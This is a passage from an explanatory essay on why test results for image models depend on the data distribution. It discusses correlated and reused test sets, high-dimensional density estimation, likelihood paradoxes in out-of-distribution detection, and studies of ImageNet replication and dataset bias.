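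Giving a guarantee for a limited list of groups is much easier. Engineers can calibrate the error bars separately for day, night and fog if each group has enough cases. The ranking method needs at least 19 calibration cases for a 95% guarantee, but a calibration set of 1,000 random images contains only about 10 in fog. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) extends the guarantee to overlapping groups, so one image can count as both night and fog. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) also allows groups defined partly by the label, such as nearby pedestrians, and cases that belong to a group only to some degree. All these methods still need someone to supply the groups, and a list made for one city may omit a condition that matters on the coast.

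### When the test cases are not a fresh random sample

Every guarantee so far assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the distribution, or at least that their order carries no information. In practice, this assumption fails in several ways.

The most common problem is correlation between test cases, as in frames of film. If 30,000 images show 100 pedestrians, with 300 nearly identical images of each, the test has about 100 independent cases, and the bound on the error rate is 3%, not 0.01%.

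Conventional software has the same problem because a sequence of inputs can enter a failure region and stay there for some time, as Salako and Zhao describe. Their model therefore includes the probability that one failure follows another. If that probability is close to 1, failures come in rare but long episodes, and a long record without failures may only mean that no episode has begun. In some of their scenarios, a record without failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few. A plausible explanation is that isolated failures are evidence against long episodes.

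Reusing a test set causes a different error. Suppose a team trains 20 models, each with a true failure probability of 0.38%, tests them all on the same 10,000 images, and reports the best result. If the models fail independently, the best one will have about 27 failures instead of 38, and the team will report 0.27%. Models trained on the same data usually fail on similar images, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If the team fixes its list of 20 models before testing, it can correct for picking the best one by using a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n for a model with no failures. This correction no longer works if the team looks at the failed images and retrains the model to handle them, because the model could then pass by memorising the test. Grote and colleagues draw the strict conclusion that a test set can be used only once.

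The third problem is that the test cases may come from a different process from the one the engineers have in mind. A bound from one city's images applies only to that city. Even within the city, the test set leaves out images that the recorder drops for lack of a range reading. If these make up 5% of what the camera sees in service and the model fails on all of them, it will fail about 5% of the time in use, even if testing puts the bound at one in 10,000. More testing with the same recorder would not narrow this gap. No one can draw a random sample from next winter either, so any claim about future use assumes that some things will stay the same.

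Records from systems already in use may not solve this problem, because their labels can be uncertain. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that accepts a self-driving car's planned movement or intervenes. If the car brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and their answer depends on the simulation they use.

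Salako and Muhammad also examine records that count failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. Four failures in 50,000 decisions could be four needless stops or four overlooked hazards. They show that an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such records even when trying to interpret them cautiously.

### Which questions need a description?

Given fresh, independent and correctly labelled cases from a process, an engineer can estimate a model's overall failure probability on that process, or test whether it is below one in 10,000, without a description of the process. The engineer can also test which of two models fails less often there, or whether this year's failure rate is higher than last year's. Conformal error bars will contain the intended share of labels on average. For these purposes the objection is correct, and it would be a mistake to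 spend months cataloguing the city's weather instead of drawing a random sample.

Engineers need a description of the distribution to answer questions about anything other than that average. To predict the failure rate on the coast from tests in the city, they need to know how the two places differ. To find out whether the model works in fog or for people in wheelchairs, they need to name those conditions. They also need to know how the data were produced to judge whether 30,000 images are 30,000 independent cases, and whether a selection rule has removed the difficult ones. They can't settle these questions from the sample alone, because the same file of images and labels could have come from 100 pedestrians or from 30,000 different people who happened to look alike.

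A partial description of the distribution is useful as long as it includes the conditions where the model fails. A buyer who knows only the shares of day, night and fog can reweight the failure rates, and an engineer who knows only that the recorder drops images without a range reading can test those images separately. A random test without failures doesn't reveal the conditions under which the model fails.

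## Why is the distribution of a complex domain so hard to know?

A complete description of a distribution gives the probability of every case. The table for daylight and dusk needed only four numbers, but a table for real photographs would be too long to write down. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, studied ImageNet, a large collection of internet photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 grey pixels. They estimate that about 10^5,180 of the 10^9,860 possible pixel arrangements are images of this kind. Anyone who wants to know such a distribution has to estimate it from a sample or summarise it with a manageable number of conditions, and both are difficult.

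### The curse of dimensionality

A continuous quantity, such as brightness, has a density instead of a list of probabilities. The density at a point is the probability of a small region around it, divided by the region's size. Engineers can estimate it by finding the share of their n samples that lie within a distance h of the point and dividing that share by the size of the region.

The choice of h is a compromise. A large region blurs the density's peaks and dips. If the density is smooth, the resulting bias is proportional to h², so the squared bias is proportional to h⁴. A small region contains few samples, so the estimate fluctuates from one sample to the next. In d dimensions the region's size is proportional to h^d, and the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/(n·h^d). The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Ignoring constants, it is smallest when the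 two are equal:

h⁴ = 1/(n·h^d), which gives h = n^(−1/(4+d)) and an error of about n^(−4/(4+d))

No other method achieves a faster rate for all densities that are smooth in this sense.

With 1,000 samples in one dimension, the error is 1,000^(−4/5), or about 0.004. Reaching the same error in ten dimensions takes about 2.5 × 10⁸ samples, because (2.5 × 10⁸)^(−4/14) is also about 0.004. Each further dimension multiplies the required number of samples by about four. For the 4,096 pixels of Guth and colleagues' images, the formula gives about 10^2,460 samples. Statisticians call this growth the curse of dimensionality.

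The curse of dimensionality applies to estimating a whole density, so it doesn't affect a random test of the failure probability. But it does make an operational profile hard to estimate, since Dong and colleagues describe the profile as a distribution over the whole input space.

### Do images have fewer dimensions than pixels?

The usual counterargument is that the number of pixels overstates how hard the distribution is to know. If a fixed camera films a lamp on a dimmer switch, each image may have a million pixels, but the position of the switch determines them all. The number of variables needed to describe the data, which is one in this example, is called the intrinsic dimension. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) cites theoretical results in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension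 and doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

"The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning" estimated the intrinsic dimension of image datasets from the distances between neighbouring images. If points lie on a surface, doubling the radius around one of them takes in about four times as many neighbours. The factor is about eight in a solid and 2^m in m dimensions. The estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, where each image has 150,528 pixel values. The ranges come from using different numbers of neighbours. As a check, the paper applied the method to artificial images from a generator with only ten varying inputs and got estimates close to ten.

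They also trained classifiers to tell two breeds of dog apart in generated images. When they raised the number of varying inputs from 16 to 128, the classifiers needed more training images to reach a given error. Resizing the images from 16 to 256 pixels per side made little difference.

These experiments support the reply, but the measured dimensions are still high enough that the formula requires very large samples. Using the intrinsic dimension instead of the number of pixels, matching the accuracy of 1,000 samples in one dimension takes about 4 million images at 7 dimensions, 16 billion at 13, 10¹⁸ at 26 and 10²⁸ at 43. MNIST contains 70,000 images, and the most widely used version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million.

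The measurements are also uncertain. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applies eight methods to 698 images of a sculpted face. The images vary in only three parameters, two for the camera's position and one for the lighting, but the estimates range from 3.5 to 25.7. For MNIST's images of the digit 1, six of the eight methods give between 7.9 and 13, and the other two give 15.4 and 84.7. Under the formula, the lowest of these estimates for the digit 1 requires about 14 million images and the highest about 10⁵³.

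*Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites intrinsic dimension estimates of 66 for images of the digit 1 and 152 for images of the digit 9, and says that the nearest-neighbour method severely underestimates the dimension. These higher estimates come from diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise. But *Energy Matching* (2025) points out that diffusion models do not learn from noise-free images, so their estimates become unreliable for the clean images whose dimension is being measured.

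Guth and colleagues doubt that a single dimension can describe a collection of photographs. They measured the dimension around individual images and found that it depends on the image and on the size of the neighbourhood. It is low for images of a small object on a blank background and close to the full 4,096 for dense textures. They conclude that the dimensions are "too high to explain how the curse of dimensionality is avoided".

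Even so, real images are easier to learn than the worst case. Guth and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of 100,000 images, and the models assigned almost the same density to each image. When trained on only 10 or 100 images each, the two models disagreed widely. The result therefore hardly depends on which 100,000 images a model is trained on. The densities could still be wrong, because both models could make the same error, as Guth and colleagues acknowledge.

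### Combinations of conditions

Engineers can describe the distribution by conditions, such as the weather, the light and the type of road, instead of by pixels. Ten factors with five possible values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Showing that a model fails on at most 1% of cases takes 300 cases without a failure. Doing this for every combination would take 2.9 billion cases, even if all combinations were equally easy to find.

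A self-driving car has to deal with many more than ten factors. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) list factors they found relevant to validating such cars and arrange them along four axes: the operational design domain, the objects and events a car may encounter, its own manoeuvres, and its faults and limitations. Their examples include blue stop signs, funeral processions, a bouncing drink can that the sensors mistake for an obstacle, and smashed insects on a sensor. They say that, in general, engineers have to consider every combination across the four axes and either make sure the car can handle it or declare it out of scope.

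They don't say how many combinations there are, and they call their list "almost certainly incomplete". The number would depend heavily on how finely engineers divide each factor. Ten factors give 59,049 combinations if each has three values and 10 billion if each has ten.

To know the distribution of a complex domain, engineers must know how often each combination of values occurs, and the separate distribution of each factor doesn't determine that. If 10% of images show rain and 10% show dusk, the share that shows both can be anywhere from 0% to 10%. For ten factors with five values each, the separate distributions require only 40 numbers, because the fifth share of each factor follows from the other four, but the joint distribution requires 9,765,624. Engineers could calculate the joint distribution from the 40 numbers if the factors were independent, but weather, light and traffic are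 clearly related.

Engineers often reduce the work by testing pairs of values. Ten factors form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 pairs of values to cover. Each test scene covers 45 of them, and a few dozen well-chosen scenes can cover them all. This works if failures depend on at most two factors, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when a pedestrian in a dark coat crosses a wet road in low sun. There are 15,000 such combinations of three values. Koopman and Fratrik warn that a combination can be dangerous even after engineers have addressed each of its parts. Testing pairs also doesn't measure how often any combination occurs.

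### Cases that have not appeared yet

Many of the possible combinations are so rare that a sample will contain none of them. Engineers can still estimate how often they will meet one that the sample lacks.

Suppose we sort 10,000 drives into types by the most unusual thing that happened on each, such as a parade or a loose horse, and 400 of the drives are the only ones of their type. If we compare each drive with the other 9,999, only those 400 have a type that doesn't appear among the others. They make up 4% of the sample, so about 4% of future drives will bring a new type.

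The same result follows from the probabilities. Let pᵢ be the probability of type i and n the number of drives. The next drive brings a new type if it is of some type i that all n earlier drives missed:

P(new type) = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

If type i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of types seen exactly once in n drives is Σ n·pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which differs only in the exponent from the probability that the next drive is of a new type, Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The share of drives whose type occurred once therefore estimates that probability. This Good–Turing estimate requires independent drives but no list of the missing types.

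A model may handle a new type, such as a loose horse, correctly the first time. But if the company tolerates a failure on one drive in 5,000, or 0.02%, the model can fail on at most one in 200 of the drives that include a new type, even if it never fails on the others.

Whether more data helps depends on how rare the missing types are. The table compares two hypothetical cities where engineers would expect about the same number of types to occur once in 10,000 drives.

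| | City with very rare types | City with less rare types |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rare types | 40,000 | 1,087 |
| Probability of each | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Types seen once in 10,000 drives | 396 | 400 |
| Types seen twice | 2 | 200 |
| Chance of a new type after 10,000 drives | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Chance of a new type after 100,000 drives | 3.6% | 0.0005% |

Ten times as much driving practically solves the problem in the city where the types are less rare. It barely helps in the other city, where even a million drives leave a 1.5% chance of a new type. Engineers can tell the two cities apart by counting the types seen twice.

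Koopman and Fratrik caution against dismissing combinations as unlikely, because in a large fleet they will happen frequently to some vehicle. If 100,000 cars each make two drives a day, an event with a one-in-a-million chance per drive happens about once every five days. At a rate of 4%, about 8,000 drives a day would involve a type missing from the engineers' sample.

The estimate depends on how finely the engineers define the types. It is 100% if they treat every drive as unique, because every type then occurs once, and 0% if they put all drives into one type. The estimate also covers only what the recording process can produce, so drives recorded from April to September may provide very little information about snow.

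### Unfamiliar images with high likelihoods

Engineers couldn't tell which conditions matter even from a perfect probability density over pixels. To a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult pedestrian 80 metres away appears 22 pixels high and perhaps 7 wide, covering about 150 pixels in an image of a million. The image's density depends mostly on the road, the buildings and the sky, so a change in the texture of the asphalt could alter it more than removing the pedestrian would.

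Many researchers nevertheless hoped that densities would at least reveal unfamiliar inputs. Their idea was to train a generative model, which learns the distribution of its training images, and reject any new image to which it gives a low density. An image's density under the model is usually called its likelihood.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using Glow, a flow model. Flow models transform images into simple random noise by reversible steps, so they can calculate likelihoods exactly. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Glow scored 3.386 on its training images, 3.464 on other CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 on photographs of house numbers, which were not in its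 training data.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference of 1.075 bits between the house numbers and the CIFAR-10 test images adds up to about 3,300 bits. On average, the model gave the house numbers a density about 10^994 times that of the test images. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem in two other kinds of generative model. After training on house numbers, Glow did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density.

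One reason is that a high density doesn't imply a high probability. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. But so many sequences have about 600 heads that the coin almost always produces one of them. A detector that rejected only improbable sequences would accept 1,000 heads, although the coin would never produce that sequence in practice.

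This suggests checking whether a likelihood is typical, neither too low nor too high. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tests this approach and finds cases where it fails. In one, a Glow model trained on photographs of faces gave CIFAR images such typical likelihoods that no cut-off could reliably reject them and still accept the faces. Guth and colleagues also found that the densities of ordinary ImageNet photographs differ by a factor of up to about 10^14,000, so the range of typical values may be too wide to exclude much.

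Nalisnick and colleagues attributed their result to the spread of the data and the curvature of the model's density. House-number images vary less from pixel to pixel than CIFAR-10 images, so they lie closer to the centre, where the density is high. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) tested this explanation by adding faint noise to the house numbers. The pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, but the likelihoods dropped below those of CIFAR-10, so the spread of the data can't be the whole explanation. (The paper gives the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but the small rise in pixel variance suggests that this is the standard deviation, about 1.6 of 255 brightness steps.)

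The noise makes an image harder to compress, which fits an explanation by Serrà and colleagues, summarised in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026). A model can predict most pixels of a smooth image from their neighbours, so it gives smooth images high likelihoods regardless of what they show.

Experiments by Lu and colleagues support a link between an image's likelihood under a model and its simplicity. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by likelihood and by how small each became under JPEG compression. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.90 for PixelCNN++ and 0.76 for a diffusion model. They then retrained three models on only the 10% of training images with the lowest likelihoods, which were the most complex. These models still gave simple images the highest likelihoods. Glow did so even after training on a single complex image, but PixelCNN++ did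 not.

These results make the agreement between Guth and colleagues' two models less reassuring. Networks trained on quite different images can produce nearly the same ranking, so a shared ranking may come from the networks rather than the data. Lu and colleagues leave the cause open. They also report one exception, a network called DINOv2. Its ranking on CIFAR-10 was mostly unrelated to the others, though on larger images it followed the general pattern. *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) reports a model that assigns higher densities to sharper images and lower densities to regular geometric patterns. This is weaker evidence than the correlations because the paper shows only example images, without a measure of complexity.

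### What newer models have changed

Better image generators have not solved the problem. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* confirms that it persists in a newer kind of flow model, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reports that exact likelihoods from diffusion models have the same limitations as those from earlier models.

More promising results have come from training the model on representations of images instead of their pixels. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) converts each image into a list of numbers, using a network already trained to recognise image content, and trains a diffusion model on these lists. The diffusion model gives high likelihoods to familiar images and low likelihoods to unfamiliar ones.

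The choice of representation can matter so much because a density depends on the units. Suppose pedestrians are equally likely to be at any distance from 10 to 40 metres, so the density in metres is uniform. An adult's height in the image is 1,750 pixels divided by the distance in metres. That height changes by 16 pixels between 10 and 11 metres, but by only 1.1 pixels between 39 and 40 metres. Both intervals have the same probability, but the farther one covers a much narrower range of heights, so its density in pixels is about 14 times as high. Switching from metres to pixels therefore changes how scenes rank by density, even though the probability of any set of scenes stays the same.

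*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood is the best possible detector of unfamiliar data if those data are spread uniformly. Whether they are uniform depends on the representation, because data that are uniform in metres aren't uniform in pixels. Engineers who pick a representation are therefore assuming which differences between images matter.

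Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, keeps the flow model but compares each image with a stored set of familiar ones. The method disturbs less similar images more strongly, which lowers their likelihood. It works even if the flow model receives noise instead of the image, so much of the information about what is familiar must come from the comparison with the stored images, not from the learned density.

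### Sampling, evaluating and describing

Generating samples, calculating densities and describing the conditions are different tasks, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. A model that generates convincing street scenes, for example, may be unable to calculate their densities or describe the conditions.

Most diffusion models learn the score, which is the slope of the logarithm of the density and points towards more probable images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that a model can learn the score without calculating a total over all possible images. To learn the density itself, a network's output has to be divided by that total so that it adds up to 1, and nobody can calculate the total for a large network. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and follows the score in small steps.

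*Diffusion-free Score Matching for Exact Conditional Sampling* (2026) notes that the slopes a network produces may not correspond to any density, just as the steps of an impossible staircase fit no real set of heights. This may be less important for generating images, but it matters for reasoning about probabilities.

Guth and colleagues describe a further problem. If daytime and night images form two clusters with almost nothing in between, a model can learn the correct slopes within each cluster without learning how much of the probability each one holds. Every image it generates could look right even if half of them showed night instead of 9%. Someone looking through a gallery of samples would not notice this error, but it matters because differences in the mix of conditions made the camera model's failure probability six times as high on the coast as in the city.

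Diffusion models can overcome this in principle, because they also learn from images with so much added noise that the clusters merge. But extracting a density from them takes a lot of computation. For 50,000 images, Guth and colleagues put the time at more than 3 hours and 20 minutes, compared with 12 seconds for their own model, which learns the density directly.

Neither samples nor densities are labelled with conditions such as fog. To find the share of foggy images, engineers could generate 10,000 images and count those with fog, but this would measure how often the generator produces fog, and they could have counted foggy images in the original recordings instead. Both counts require a person or a program to recognise fog.

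Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, point out that image collections rarely have labels for the conditions that safety experts care about, and that adding them by hand is often too expensive. They use CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to label pedestrians by attributes such as age and clothing colour. In earlier tests, CLIP labelled portraits well but did worse on real street scenes, with their awkward poses, poor light and partly hidden people.

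Small labelling errors can greatly distort the failure rate measured for a rare condition. Suppose an automatic labeller correctly labels 99% of foggy images and 99% of all other images. If 100 of 10,000 images from the city are foggy, it labels 99 foggy images and 99 other images as "fog", so only half of the images with that label show fog. The camera model fails on 20% of the images that do show fog and almost none of the others, so its measured failure rate in fog is about 10%.

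Gannamaneni and colleagues derive a formula that corrects for such errors if engineers know how often the labeller is wrong. In this example it recovers the true 20%. The formula assumes that the model fails equally often on the foggy images that the labeller recognises and those that it misses, and likewise for the clear images. This wasn't always true in their experiments. Both the camera model and the labeller may well fail on a pedestrian who is barely visible.

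## What have studies of real datasets shown about their inputs and labels?

A published image dataset usually comes with a description of where the images came from, what the collectors searched for and how annotators checked the results. If that description specified the distribution well enough, following it again would give a fresh sample from the same distribution, and a model would fail about equally often on both samples. In 2019, researchers collected new images this way for two of the most widely used image datasets, and every model they tested failed more often on the new images.

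### Rebuilding two test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). The makers of CIFAR-10 had paid students to pick suitable images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 nouns. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its noun. In the airplane class, the most common noun was "stealth bomber" and the third most common was "stealth fighter", so "photographs of airplanes" describes that class poorly. They matched the share of each common noun in their new CIFAR-10 test set. One of them selected images, as the students had, and another checked the selections, as the original researchers had, which produced 2,000 new images.

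A new test set for ImageNet contains 10,000 images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, reviewed the candidate images. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and clicked on every one that showed a named object, and at least ten workers saw each image.

| Model | Failures, original test set | Failures, new test set |
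|---|---|---|
| Best CIFAR-10 model | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| VGG, a standard network, on CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 15.1% |
| Best ImageNet model | 17.1% | 27.8% |
| AlexNet, a network from 2012, on ImageNet | 43.5% | 56.0% |

Write P for the original distribution, P′ for the new one and F for a model's failure region, and let p̂ and p̂′ be the failure rates on the two test sets. The increase then has three parts:

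p̂′ − p̂ = [p̂′ − P′(F)] + [P′(F) − P(F)] + [P(F) − p̂]

The first bracket is sampling error in the new test set. It can't explain an increase of 11 percentage points, because the 95% margin of error with 10,000 images is at most one point. The last bracket is mainly the bias from reusing a test set, which makes models look more accurate than they are. Researchers had tuned their models to the old CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for about ten years. If tuning were responsible, the later models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test set came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concede that this check would miss a loss from tuning that was the same for every model. They still consider the middle bracket, a difference between the distributions, the most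 likely cause.

A further experiment supports the researchers. They shuffled most of the CIFAR-10 training images together with the original test images, made five random splits, and retrained three models on each. Accuracy stayed within one point of the original figure on every split, whereas VGG lost more than eight points on the new test set. Random splitting therefore reproduced the original distribution, while repeating the collection procedure did not, even with great care and the original documentation.

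The difference was also very hard to detect. A network trained to tell old CIFAR-10 test images from new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing in a test of 800 images. Even someone who knew the correct labels, and guessed "new" whenever VGG failed on an image and "old" whenever it succeeded, would do little better. VGG fails on 15.1% of the new images and succeeds on 93.0% of the old ones, so with equal numbers of each, this guess would be right about 54% of the time. A change can therefore double a model's failures and still leave two sets of images almost impossible to tell apart. Nine graduate students who labelled the hardest images from each set did 0.8 percentage points better on the new ones on average, so the new images don't seem to be harder for people, though Recht and colleagues call this result preliminary.

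"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" shows how much one detail of dataset construction mattered by drawing three test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates. The sets differed only in how they used each image's selection frequency, which is the share of workers who clicked on it.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
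| Match the original images' frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Require at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets could be described as "correctly labelled Flickr photographs of 1,000 kinds of object", yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between them. The first row was puzzling because the models did much worse on the matched images than on the originals, even though the originals had an average selection frequency of 0.71, which suggests the matched images were, if anything, slightly easier.

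### How noisy votes changed the new test set

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of the fall in accuracy on ImageNet-v2 to the way its images were matched to ImageNet's by selection frequency. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would select it as an example of its class. Ten votes per image give only a rough estimate of that share, and images from different sources with the same estimate can differ, on average, in their true frequencies.

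Suppose there are only two kinds of image. Nine workers in ten would select a clear image, but only one in two would select a doubtful one. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their images, so 90% of the originals are clear, against 30% of the unfiltered candidates from Flickr. Now take one original and one candidate that each received 7 votes out of 10. A clear image gets exactly 7 votes with probability 0.057 and a doubtful one with probability 0.117. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the original is clear is

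0.9 × 0.057 / (0.9 × 0.057 + 0.1 × 0.117) ≈ 0.81

For the candidate, the same calculation with 0.3 and 0.7 in place of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.17. The two images have the same number of votes, but their expected true selection frequencies are about 0.83 and 0.57. Treating them as equally easy therefore replaces an image that is probably clear with one that is probably doubtful.

The errors in the votes average out to zero for any given image, but they don't cancel in the matching, because the pool contains many more doubtful images with lucky votes than clear images with unlucky ones. Engstrom and colleagues compare the matching to tossing fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. Only new tosses can distinguish the kept coins from coins with two heads.

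They also derive how much of the unfiltered pool gets through. If the true selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β for the pool and α + 1 and β for the originals, then matching on n votes per image produces a mixture:

new test set = n/(n + α + β) × originals + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × pool

With α = β = 2 and ten votes, the new test set behaves as if 71% of it came from the original distribution and 29% directly from the pool. With 40 votes, the pool's share falls to 9%, but no finite number of votes eliminates it. The beta distributions are only an illustration, and the real curves have a different shape.

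Engstrom and colleagues then collected new votes by showing each image to 40 workers, with original and new images mixed together. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the new images, so the new images were about 5 points behind, not 2 points ahead as they had seemed. Both averages were higher than in 2019, probably because the new study accepted only workers with a good record. The bias also appears in the 2019 data when only half of the votes are used for matching. Those votes overstate the chosen images' selection frequency by 2 to 3 points compared with the other half.

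To measure the effect on accuracy, the researchers estimated how models would perform on the new images if clear and doubtful ones occurred in their original proportions. Reweighting by the 40 new votes reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even 40 votes leave some noise, so this figure still has a weaker form of the same bias. Modeling the true frequencies behind the votes reduced the estimated drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

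Some of the remaining 3.6 points may have a similar cause. The model does not account for some workers clicking more readily than others. The original images also passed two inspections, several years apart, and the workers may have applied slightly different standards each time, while the new images passed only one. After the correction, each point gained on the old ImageNet test set corresponded to a gain of 1.01 points (±0.09) on the new one. This ratio is no longer clearly above 1, but there is still no sign that later models had merely adapted to the old test.

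The correction applies only to ImageNet, because researchers chose the CIFAR-10 images by eye instead of matching vote counts, and nobody can reweight their judgement. A full description of ImageNet's distribution would have to include how many workers voted on each image, who they were and what share had to agree, which few people who train a model on ImageNet would think to mention.

### Telling datasets apart

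If two image datasets were random samples from the same distribution, nobody could tell which one a new image came from except by luck. Torralba and Efros used this idea in a 2011 test called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier on images from 12 datasets, and it recognised the source of new images far more often than chance. *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022) reports their conclusion that most of the bias came from the datasets' different goals, and that some remained even when they compared only cut-out objects of the same kind.

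Networks can also tell later datasets apart, even though these are much larger and less selective. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with YFCC (100 million Flickr images), CC (12 million images from across the internet) and DataComp (a billion images from a general crawl of the web). They trained a network on a million images from each, and it identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy exceeded 80% for 16 of the 20 possible groups of three drawn from six datasets. As a control, they divided YFCC at random into three parts and trained networks to tell those apart. The networks could memorise the training images if there were few enough, but they did no better than guessing on new images.

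People find the task difficult. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse as many labelled examples as they liked, averaged 45.4% accuracy. They mentioned white backgrounds and product shots as signs of DataComp, and people and scenery as signs of YFCC.

The gap between people's accuracy of 45.4% and the network's 84.7% suggests that the network used something people overlook. Liu and He considered traces of image processing, such as compression, and tried to destroy them by adding noise, blurring the images or changing the colours. The network's accuracy stayed above 75% in each of these tests, so they concluded that such traces were not the main reason for the gap.

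Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, looked for the cues by keeping only one kind of information from each image and training a new classifier on what was left. Their classifier for the unaltered images scored 82.0%, after shorter training than Liu and He used.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |
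| All pixels, in random order | 52.2% |
| One-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| Map of which kind of object is where | 69.8% |
| Estimated depth of each point | 73.1% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |

A model can identify an image's dataset from its average colour alone more often than chance, mostly because YFCC images are darker than the rest. Judging by the captions, YFCC has more outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp has more isolated products and graphics. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this difference arose partly because DataComp's makers kept images that resembled ImageNet's, which tend to show one central object. If so, a choice made for ImageNet in the 2000s has shaped an otherwise unrelated dataset of a billion images.

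In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) dispute this emphasis on content and argue that the networks mostly recognise an image's original size. Researchers resize all images to the same dimensions before training, which leaves faint patterns in the pixels that depend on the original size. DataComp has many images around 100 pixels across, and CC has many around 640.

To test the idea, Saleknia and Sabokrou generated textures that depict nothing and gave them to networks trained on the real images. Of 1,000 textures 100 pixels across, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. Of 1,000 textures 640 pixels across, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC. When the researchers shrank every real image to 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224, which blurs the patterns, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%. Networks trained only on the difference between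 each image and a resized copy of it scored 88% to 89%, better than networks trained on the images themselves.

These experiments are strong evidence that the networks use traces of resizing, but weaker evidence that content hardly matters. Shrinking an image to 112 pixels removes fine detail along with the traces, and the difference between an image and its resized copy still contains the outlines of objects. In the earlier study, outlines alone were enough for 73.2% accuracy.

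To measure content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou converted the images into lists of numbers with DINOv2, a network trained on randomly resized crops. They expect this training to keep image size from affecting the network's output. They then used an algorithm to sort the images into three groups without giving it any information about the datasets. The groups matched the datasets for only 46.95% of images, so Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the datasets' contents barely differ.

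That conclusion goes too far, because a sorting algorithm finds the largest differences among images, which may not be the ones that separate the datasets. Suppose two datasets each contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, with white backgrounds in one and gardens in the other. An algorithm that sorts the images into cats and dogs will match the datasets no better than chance, although the background always identifies the source. In their own results, a simple classifier that used the same DINOv2 numbers, but was trained with dataset labels, was right 66.9% of the time. If DINOv2 ignores image size, as they argue, most of that accuracy must come from content. Zeng and colleagues obtained a similar figure from captions, which can't contain a resizing pattern, though a captioning model may describe small images differently. These results suggest that content alone identifies the source about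 two thirds of the time, and that resizing accounts for much of the rest.

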